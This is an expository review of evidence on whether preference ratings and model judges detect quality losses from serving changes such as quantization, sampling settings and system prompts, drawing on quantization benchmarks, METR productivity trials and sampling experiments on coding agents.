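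Adjustments of this kind often change the rankings of different models very little. The ranking from Hou and colleagues' analysis had a correlation of 0.92 with SciArena's published one. But if a serving change, such as a new system prompt, made every answer longer by about the same amount, *x* would hardly vary, and the operator could estimate only the sum of the difference in strength and the effect of length from the votes. To separate the two, the operator would need to estimate *β* from other data, such as pairs of answers of different lengths from the same version. The adjustment also covers only features that somebody has thought to measure, and it doesn't help raters notice mistakes.

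Search Arena tested Perplexity's search model, sonar-pro, at two settings. The model won 63.9% of its comparisons on average with a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. Voters evidently responded to the change, but models with the larger setting also cited more sources, so the higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean the answers were more accurate. The same change made no significant difference to GPT-4o.

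### Mistakes that people do catch

People are good at noticing some failures. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question, and raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Raters also agreed with each other much more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). The cautious system prompt raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers, and those answers received the lowest quality scores. If raters vote against nearly every unnecessary refusal, a test would need only about 150 votes to catch an increase of that size. A preference test is therefore likely to catch a serving change that makes a model refuse, ramble or answer the wrong question.

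Crowd votes also contain information about less obvious differences. Excluding ties, three experts who re-judged 100 Search Arena comparisons agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random votes. Miroyan and colleagues treat neither the experts nor the voters as correct, because only the person who wrote the question knows what they wanted. The graduate students who re-judged Chatbot Arena votes picked the same overall winners as the crowd. Enough noisy votes like these can identify the better of two clearly different models.

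Time also affects what raters notice. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. Careful readers could therefore find the correct answers, but raters with three minutes misjudged more than 40% of the original model's answers. An operator could give raters more time but would get fewer judgements for the same money.

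Experts doing professional code review have both time and tools. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The extra review kept some of the gain in coding productivity from reaching finished software. The study counted reviewers' objections but did not measure how many bugs they missed.

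Judging finished work can also reveal weaknesses in models that score well on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, even though two of the models lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. An operator who relied only on benchmarks could miss such failures.

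### Feeling faster and being faster

People can misjudge how much a coding agent helps them even after using it for weeks, when they know it far better than a rater with three minutes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

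The slowdown is specific to those developers and the tools of early 2025. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial with 96 Google engineers and estimates that AI made them about 21% faster on a complex task, with a wide margin of error. METR later repeated its own experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten developers from METR's first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

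METR considers the second set of results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most, and METR believes developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The slowdown measured in 2025 therefore can't be used to judge current tools.

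The gap of about 40 percentage points between how much people believed AI sped them up and their measured speedup is more relevant to preference ratings, but it comes from one small trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. At that point, METR knew of no other study that had compared such beliefs with measured speed for the same people. But it looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and METR concluded that both had overstated the gain.

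None of these experiments measures how well users notice when a familiar tool gets worse. The 2025 trial compared working with AI to working without it, and regular users may be more sensitive to a change between two versions. But people's sense of their own speed can be wrong by 40 percentage points, so it is weak evidence against a loss of a few percent.

A more recent METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by measuring the work itself. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. An operator could run the same experiment with two versions of one service, and the program's running time would show a difference even if participants didn't notice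 it. But the experiment would require up to eight hours of skilled work per person, which few serving changes would justify.

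## Experiments on quantized models: ratings and test scores

Quantization is an easy serving change for outsiders to study because they can download an open model, round its weights and give both versions the same prompts. Several groups have done this and collected both ratings and test scores, although the ratings often came from a language model.

### Llama 3.1 405B at 16 and 8 bits

When Meta released an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B, many people doubted that it could match the 16-bit original. Chatbot Arena listed the two versions separately, and voters compared each with the same other models in blind tests. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) lists the October 16 scores for hard prompts as 1337 points for the 16-bit version, from 10,702 votes, and 1332 points for the 8-bit version, from 16,287 votes, each plus or minus 6.

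A five-point gap means an expected win rate of 49.3% for the 8-bit version. If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, the true win rate could be from about 48.1% to 50.5%. At the lower end, voters would notice damage in about 4% of conversations. If they noticed only half of the damage, quantization could have damaged about 8% of the hard conversations.

The votes alone therefore don't rule out a regression, but test scores make one unlikely. Kurtić and colleagues made their own quantized versions of the same model and scored them in several ways. Their 8-bit floating-point format stores each number in a short form of scientific notation, so the values it can represent are closer together near zero.

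| Llama 3.1 405B | 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven easier tests | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Average of six harder tests | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |
| Hardest mathematics problems | 38.9 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Arena-Hard (model judge) | 67.4 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 66.5 |

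The 8-bit floating-point version shows no detectable loss, and neither do the 8-bit versions of the family's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. A preference test that passes this format therefore gives the correct result.

The evidence for the 8-bit integer version is less clear. It scores 3.1 points lower on the hardest mathematics problems and 2.8 points lower with the model judge. However, the intervals for the judge's scores overlap, and the mathematics score has no published interval. The quantization method matters as much as the number of bits. Kurtić and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an 8-bit integer version of this model lost ten points on the harder tests. With careful tuning, they reduced the loss to under one point.

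### A small loss within the judge's margin of error

Operators have a strong reason to quantize models to 4 bits. With 4-bit weights, the 405B model ran on four GPUs instead of 16, and each query cost a sixth to a fifth as much when the machine handled one request at a time.

The smallest model in the family, with 8 billion weights, scored slightly lower at this precision. Of the 16 test scores that Kurtić and colleagues report for it, 14 fell, and the average across all 16 dropped by about one point. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance, even though some of the tests overlap. The model's Arena-Hard score fell from 25.8 to 24.0, with a margin of error of about two points on each score. An operator who required only that the judge find no significant difference would have approved the change.

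This nearly fits the full pattern, in which a model passes a preference test after a serving change despite a measured drop in test scores. But the judge was a language model, the drop was small, and nobody used the result to approve a release.

AWQ, another 4-bit method, protects the weights that matter most to the model's activations. Applied to the same model, it matched GPTQ on the general-knowledge and reasoning tests but did worse on HumanEval, where the 16-bit model solved 67.3% of the tasks, the GPTQ version 67.1% and the AWQ version 63.0%. The AWQ version's Arena-Hard score also fell furthest, to 22.3.

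Judges easily detect much coarser rounding. *QUASAR* (2026) describes a 2-bit method that retrains the model to tolerate the rounding, so it isn't strictly a serving change. A model judge compared the 2-bit models with their full-precision originals on 128 prompts from real chats. Its preferences correspond to win rates of about 35% for one 2-bit model and 27% for another, and both intervals are well below 50%. Ratings are most likely to miss a loss of a point or two.

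### Answers that flip

A model can keep its test score while changing many of its answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, ran six quantized versions of the Llama 2 and Yi chat models through seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped, meaning that they went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If *R→W* and *W→R* are the numbers of flips in each direction among *N* questions, then

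$$\text{flips} = \frac{(R{\to}W) + (W{\to}R)}{N}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{(W{\to}R) - (R{\to}W)}{N}.$$

Rounding corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding changes the probabilities slightly, and a slight change is more likely to alter the model's first choice when the margin is narrow. One 4-bit format changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

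Suppose a model with these rates answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. About 30 right answers become wrong, and 53 wrong answers change to a different option. If a third of those 53 become correct, the model gains 18 right answers and its accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If half do, it gains 26 and accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. In either case, about 50 answers switch between right and wrong.

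A flip is not a loss in itself, because a user who gets 26 new right answers and 30 new wrong ones is barely worse off. Dutta and colleagues call flips a warning that may or may not lead to worse work. Flips can also occur without any real change in the model. Kübler and colleagues (2026) note that even provably lossless changes to low-level code alter some outputs through rounding.

The researchers looked for actual harm using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scored out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at 16 bits, between 7.00 and 7.23 in three 8-bit formats, and as low as 6.80 at 4 bits. Scores on the second, harder turn fell by up to 10%. Only the largest drops stand out clearly, because GPT-4's scoring is noisy. The 13-billion-weight model appeared to improve by 0.35 points in one 8-bit format, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to this noise.

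The researchers also read the answers themselves. When a user asked for only the books published after 1980, the 4-bit model included some from 1954. Both quantized models wrongly described what happens to a satellite's orbit when the satellite slows down. The researchers knew which model had written each answer and chose ten examples from about 30 with similar problems, so these examples don't show how common such mistakes were. Still, the ratings in this study revealed something that the accuracy tests had missed.

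One 8-bit format, GPTQ with 16-bit activations, produced almost no flips. With it, the two smallest Llama models matched their original MT-Bench scores, and Llama 2 70B's score fell less than with any other format.

### Raters who found more than the tests

The clearest case of people noticing damage that automatic scores understated comes from Cohere, which develops language models. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) reduced the weights of Command R+, a 103-billion-weight model, to 4 bits. For each language, native speakers compared the 4-bit and 16-bit models' answers to 150 difficult prompts, without knowing which model had produced which answer.

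| Language | Average change in automatic scores | Change reported from human ratings | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −1.7% | −16.0% | 42.0% |
| French | −0.3% | −16.6% | 41.7% |

The two percentages use different scales. The automatic figure is the average relative change in several test scores. The human figure appears to be the win rate's difference from 50%, divided by 50%, which is the formula the paper gives for its model judges. On that reading, −16.0% means that raters noticed damage in 16% of the prompts, after subtracting those where they preferred the new version. The nearly tenfold difference between the Japanese figures therefore doesn't mean that the raters were ten times as sensitive as the tests.

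Averaging also hid part of the loss. The published averages with and without mathematics imply that the Japanese mathematics score fell by about 8%, while the other five measures fell by only 0.4% on average. An operator who looked at each test separately would have seen a warning in Japanese, but only a weak one in French.

With 150 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about four points, so the Japanese and French results are each only about two standard errors below 50%. Some of the other figures look like noise, such as the Korean raters penalising the gentler 8-bit version more than the 4-bit one. The combined result for the four non-English languages is stronger, because the 4-bit model won about 45% of 600 comparisons, more than 2.5 standard errors below 50%. The four sets of prompts are translations of one another, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

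The raters were native speakers and the prompts were hard, the conditions in which a preference test works best. On an easier set of 150 prompts per language, the same model won about 48% of comparisons, and Japanese raters slightly preferred it, so a team that tested only on easy prompts could well have approved the change.

On the difficult prompts, GPT-4 as a judge gave an average of −12.1%, similar to the human raters' −10.5%. A reward model gave −7.7% and showed no loss in Japanese. With 8-bit weights, ratings and tests were again consistent, and neither showed a detectable loss. The human average was −2.8%, well within the range of chance, and automatic scores fell by 0.2%.

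### Calibrating a judge

A rating is hard to interpret without knowing how much it varies when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026) measured that variation as part of the experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*.

Kaplan gave 220 prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. They covered English prose, Chinese prose, short Python functions, arithmetic word problems, and a set of hard mathematics and programming problems. The unmodified model answered each prompt twice and each altered version answered once. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated every answer on its own from 1 to 7, without knowing which version had written it. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the ratings of the unmodified model's two answers, an altered version's score on a prompt is

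$$\Delta = r_{\text{altered}} - \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2}.$$

Because *r*₁ and *r*₂ come from the same model under the same conditions, their average difference should be zero even if the judge is biased. Kaplan measured −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. The difference on a single prompt had a standard deviation of 0.94. When the judge rated some answers twice, its inconsistency was only 0.26. Most of the noise came from the random sampling of answers, so an operator would reduce it by adding prompts rather than finding a better judge.

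A second check used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model gives a token probability *q* and the full model gives it *p*, the software accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). After a rejection, the software samples a replacement from the tokens for which *p* is greater than *q*, in proportion to *p* − *q*.

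Suppose the full model gives *passed* a probability of 60% and *failed* 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The software accepts three quarters of the *passed* proposals, which make up 60% of all proposals, and every *failed* proposal, which make up another 20%. It rejects the remaining 20% and replaces them with *failed*. The output is then 60% *passed* and 40% *failed*, the same as from the full model alone.

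Any loss the judge found here would therefore point to a software fault. Kaplan caught two bugs this way during development. In the final run, the score was 0.05, and the interval included zero.

As a third check, Kaplan included two versions with known losses. Both skipped the later layers of the network to save time. The judge detected both losses in the expected order, though they were nearly twice as large as Kaplan had predicted. A version counted as equivalent to the original only if its 90% interval lay entirely within 0.3 points of zero, a margin Kaplan had fixed in advance.

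| Average change in rating | Qwen, 4-bit | Qwen, 3-bit | Llama 3.1 8B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | +0.09 | −0.46 | −1.49 |
| Python functions | −0.06 | −0.84 | −3.11 |
| Arithmetic | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Chinese prose | −0.16 | −0.91 | −2.02 |
| Hard problems | +0.24 | −1.11 | −1.86 |
| All prompts | +0.01 | −0.70 | −1.84 |

Across all prompts, the 4-bit version of Qwen and a 4-bit version of Llama were equivalent to the originals. Kaplan concludes that this holds in every domain, but Qwen's intervals for Chinese and for hard problems were too wide to show equivalence, so those two results are inconclusive. The 3-bit versions were clearly worse, by amounts that varied with the subject and model. The 3-bit Qwen's loss on English prose was less than half its loss on hard problems, so testing it only on English prose would have understated the damage.

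Scores from answer keys and hidden tests supported the ratings. The unmodified Qwen solved 19 of 27 mathematics problems on one run and 15 on the other, while the 4-bit version solved 18 and the 3-bit version solved 12. On 13 programming tasks with hidden tests, the unmodified model passed 8 on one run and 7 on the other, while the 4-bit version passed 6 and the 3-bit version passed 2.

The judge was also good at recognising wrong answers. On Qwen's hard problems it rated correct answers 6.07 on average and wrong ones 2.45, and it never rated a wrong answer 6 or higher, whereas Wen and colleagues' human raters often approved wrong answers. But the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, is far more capable than the two small models it rated. An operator testing a leading model may have no judge that is far more capable than that model.

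Kaplan's results also suggest why rounding harms calculations more than prose. The 3-bit and full versions of Qwen predicted different next words more often in English prose than in arithmetic, but in prose the alternatives are usually interchangeable. In an earlier experiment with the same model, replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for replacing a punctuation mark.

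### Where the damage falls

Losses at a given precision tend to be larger in small models and on tasks with many dependent steps. The table includes results from *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested three models in Bangla.

| Task | Model | Precision | Score before and after | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4-bit weights | 30.1, 24.6 | −5.5 | Kurtić and colleagues |
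| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 4-bit weights | 67.8, 65.6 | −2.2 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| School mathematics in five languages | Command R 35B | 4-bit weights | 49.8, 43.3 | −6.5 | Marchisio and colleagues |
| School mathematics in five languages | Command R+ 103B | 4-bit weights | 70.6, 68.6 | −2.0 | Marchisio and colleagues |
| Hard mathematics, two runs averaged before the change | Qwen2.5 7B | 3-bit weights | 63, 44 | −19 | Kaplan |
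| Long documents (RULER) | Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit weights | 82.8, 81.1 | −1.7 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| Long documents (RULER) | Llama 3.1 70B | 4-bit weights | 83.3, 82.2 | −1.1 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| Exam questions in Bangla | GPT-OSS 20B | 8-bit weights | 36.9, 23.3 | −13.6 | *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* |

Even with 20 answers per question, the competition scores each have a margin of error of five to seven points, so neither drop is certain on its own. But of the six reasoning models that Kurtić and colleagues tested at 4 bits, the smallest lost 6.5% of its average score, while the others lost between 0.5% and 2.8%. Similarly, the smallest coding model in Patodiya's tests failed its non-inferiority test at 4 bits.

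The evidence is mixed on whether quantization harms some languages more than others. Marchisio and colleagues found that automatic scores fell further in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in European languages. With the cruder of two 4-bit methods, Command R+ lost an average of 1.9% in those four languages and 0.7% in the European ones. The human ratings don't show the same divide, as French raters reported the largest loss. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no extra damage outside English for Llama 3.3 70B, but it used only automatic scores and acknowledges that native speakers might notice unnatural phrasing that those scores miss. Kaplan suggests that large models tolerate 4 bits better, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Marchisio's raters found losses in a model with 103 billion weights.

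Broad scores can also hide losses in narrower skills. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) compressed six models and tested them on ten benchmarks. At 4 bits, the models largely kept their ability to write a working program on the first try. They retained broad academic knowledge better than obscure facts about particular people and characters. They also remained better at following individual instructions than at satisfying every instruction in a prompt. The differences were modest for quantization and larger for pruning, which removes weights.

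Some 8-bit versions perform much worse than the original model. On the Bangla exam questions, the 8-bit GPT-OSS model scored about the same as random guessing among four options, while quantized versions of Llama and Qwen stayed close to their original scores. A failure this complete looks more like a fault in the conversion or the software than ordinary rounding, though the cause is unknown. Dutta and colleagues found similarly large differences between models with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that also rounds activations. It turned 36% of Yi-34b's right answers on MMLU into wrong ones, but only 3% of Llama 2 70B's. An operator therefore has to test the exact model and file it plans to serve.

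The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of tests on agents. None of the tests in the table involves tools or a long series of actions, over which rare mistakes can add up. The tests also don't cover a quantized KV cache, whose effect on accuracy Kurtić and colleagues list as an open question.

### Right answers with worse reasoning

Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, report that quantized models can reach the right answer but explain it badly, which accuracy scores don't show. They collected 30,000 worked answers from five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, at 32, 16 and 4 bits. Accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points. Another language model then marked each correct answer as either properly reasoned or "hollow", meaning that the reasoning was incomplete or impossible to check.

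| Share of hollow answers | 32-bit | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 13.8% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.8% | 25.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 30.8% | 30.1% | 30.2% |

In these figures, hollow answers became less common at 4 bits in every model, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they increased. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of the change came between 32 and 16 bits, before the 4-bit rounding that the paper is about. It is also puzzling that the paper reports Qwen's fall of 5.3 points as not significant, since its power analysis gives an 89% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

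Oladri and colleagues found some evidence that the smallest model makes different kinds of errors after quantization. Among its wrong answers, the share that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% to 78% at 4 bits, and a second model judge agreed with about 81% of the labels in that category. But an accuracy test already counts these wrong answers. The labels may also be unreliable. In the paper's example of a wrong answer with a skipped step, the model was asked how far a car travels in 2.5 hours at 60 miles per hour and answered 150 miles, which is correct.

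## Experiments on sampling settings, prompts and safety filters

Unlike quantization, changes to sampling settings, system prompts and safety filters do not alter a model's weights. Few experiments on these changes both collect human ratings and check answers against a key, so most of the evidence covers either preference or accuracy.

### Sampling, chat scores and correct answers

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared it on seven models with random sampling at temperature 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens. AlpacaEval 2, like Arena-Hard, uses a language model as judge, while GSM8K and HumanEval check correctness. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when sampling replaced greedy decoding.

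| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +0.5 | −4.9 | −0.7 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | +2.4 | −5.1 | −3.2 | −26.7 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | +0.5 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −12.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | +1.0 | −5.8 | −1.9 | −19.1 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | +0.1 | −1.9 | −3.7 | −15.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | +0.9 | −7.6 | −11.5 | −19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.4 | +0.1 | −3.9 | −11.9 |

Sampling raised the AlpacaEval scores of six of the seven models but lowered the share of working programs for all seven. An operator who checked only AlpacaEval could have approved the change. This is close to a case of human ratings missing a capability regression, except that no human rated the answers. Four of the six gains were also smaller than the standard deviation across sampling runs, so the results are better evidence that AlpacaEval missed the loss than that its judge preferred sampling.

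The choice of questions seems to matter more than the judge, because Arena-Hard also uses a model judge and its scores fell for six models. Song and colleagues note that half of AlpacaEval's questions seek information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve coding. The same split appears within WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real users. Sampling barely changed Llama 3 8B's score on creative tasks (42.2 to 42.4) but lowered its score on coding and debugging by a third (24.1 to 16.0). At a temperature of 1.5, the same model struggled with mathematics and code but still did fairly well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

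Most of these models are small, and all date from 2024 or earlier. Other experiments found much smaller effects at ordinary temperatures. In *EVALOOOP* (2025), 13 models repeatedly wrote and summarised a program, and they sustained an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. In *QuantEval* (2026), which tests financial knowledge and coding, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed accuracy by less than a point, and the share of programs that ran changed by at most 1.7 points.

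### Small errors over many steps

These tests mostly ask for one short answer, whereas an agent samples thousands of tokens over many steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to find the number of steps *H* at which the success rate has fallen to *s*:

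$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If a change in sampling lowers *p* from 99.9% to 99.7%, success over 100 steps falls from 90% to 74%. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time falls from about 693 steps to 231.

The calculation assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it repairs 80% of its mistakes, the same change lowers success over 100 steps from 98% to 94%, a loss of 4 points instead of 16. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises a similar objection to the computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that a small chance of error in each token must eventually ruin a long text. Models look back over what they have written, so errors aren't independent, and in some texts the error rate falls at certain points. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that finished a million-step task by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and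 correcting errors along the way.

A model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3 32B was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by turn 15. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, models made more errors on later turns, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. Changing the temperature did not alter the trends, so the experiment supports the general worry about errors in long tasks but gives no evidence that sampling causes them.

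*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes the independence of errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. It suggests that real outcomes are closer to all or nothing, with an agent either finishing well or going badly off course. An operator therefore can't work out the damage to long tasks from the error rate on short ones.

### When unlikely words get in

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly tested sampling on long tasks. Their coding agents had to repair real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, and a repair counted only if it passed the project's tests. The table gives the share of 100 faults that Qwen3.5 9B repaired.

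| Cut-off rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k, *k* = 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| Top-nσ, *n* = 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% |

Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In the earlier toy example, a fraction of 0.1 excludes *sang* at temperature 1, because 2% is less than a tenth of 64%, but includes it at temperature 2, because 8% is more than a tenth of 45%. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose raw scores are within *n* standard deviations of the highest. Temperature divides the gaps between scores and their standard deviation by the same number, so changing it doesn't affect which tokens are kept.

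With a real vocabulary, the set of tokens that top-p keeps grows fastest as temperature rises. It typically kept two tokens per step at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. One stray character can make a shell command unusable. At temperature 1.5, agents using top-p produced 6.6 malformed commands per task, compared with 0.08 for agents using top-nσ.

The order in which a serving program applies the temperature and the cut-off also affects the output. Common programs such as vLLM apply the temperature first, while llama.cpp applies the cut-off first by default. When Roush and colleagues applied the cut-off first, long stories generated with min-p kept their quality up to temperature 3. An operator could therefore change a model's behaviour by moving it to another serving program, even with the same settings.

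A preference test would detect the worst of these failures because the writing also deteriorates sharply. On LongBench-Write, a writing test scored by a model, all the cut-off rules scored about 80 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the three that failed worst scored between 21 and 43.

Another experiment by Roush and colleagues is more troubling for anyone who relies on ratings. Top-nσ often leaves only one candidate token, and very long stories then tend to get stuck repeating themselves, so the researchers tried always keeping at least two. At temperature 2, the share of stories that ended in a loop fell from 75% to 2% and the judge's quality scores held steady, so a team that tested the rule only on fiction would have seen an improvement. But coding agents with the same rule repaired only 22% of their problems, while those without it had repaired between 46% and 72% in various runs at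 that temperature. The rule kept a second token even where a command allowed only one correct choice, and malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per task.

Operators rarely set temperatures this high. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, lists common defaults of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp, and 1.0 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. La Rosa tested 13 open models at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 without cutting off unlikely tokens. From 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. Most of the losses came from responses that hit the length limit or never stated an answer, which readers would probably have noticed.

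Training affects how fragile a model is. Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model but had different further training, and Hermes 3 lost half as much. Similarly, Roush and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B repaired about half of its problems at temperature 1.5 under every rule, including those that ruined the Qwen agents. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test, so the exact losses are uncertain, but the gap between the two groups is large. An operator can't assume that a safe temperature for one model is safe for another.

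Even within the normal range of temperatures, the evidence on accuracy is mixed. In tests by Roush and colleagues with top-p at 0.95, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 lowered accuracy on one set of competition problems from 42.4% to 37.5%. On a second set, with a partly different group of models, accuracy was almost unchanged (57.2% at 0.6 and 57.1% at 1).

### Low temperatures and loops

Reasoning models can also fail when an operator sets the temperature as low as possible to avoid the errors that high temperatures can introduce. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for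 the larger model whose answers it had trained on. The smaller model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

Their explanation starts with the model's failure to learn which next step is right. Suppose that in the training text, the writer makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the right next step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% over all five and gives each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. A higher temperature lets the model escape the repetition, but the model still gives the right step too little probability, so it takes longer than it should.

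Loops also reduce accuracy. In Roush and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, greedy decoding scored 30.6%, about ten points below top-nσ at any temperature they tried. Greedy decoding was the better choice for mathematics in the older models that Song and colleagues tested, so a rule of thumb from one generation of models may reduce accuracy in the next.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in a 2024 paper that included both human ratings and tests with known answers. They reported that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p with human raters. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-analysed the data and found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, all for plain sampling without a cut-off.

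The original analysis had also pooled every setting into a single test. One setting used top-p with *p* at 0.1, which keeps very few words, and the min-p researchers later changed it. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped that group of settings and ran 12 separate tests, comparing min-p with each of its two rivals on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Five tests favoured min-p at the usual 5% level. But if there were no real differences, 12 independent tests would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. After they corrected for this, only min-p's higher quality score than plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant.

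The re-analysis refutes the claim that min-p has a consistent advantage, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, so it may have a small advantage that the study was too small to confirm. However, the comparisons share the same min-p scores, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence. In a second human study, which the min-p team ran in response, min-p scored higher than the other samplers only at settings where its own scores were lower than at gentler settings.

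Schaeffer and colleagues then ran GSM8K on several small models at temperatures from 0 to 3. Trying more settings gives a sampler more chances of a lucky high score, so they compared each sampler's best result after an equal number of tries. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. With a different prompt format, it beat them on two of 12 models.

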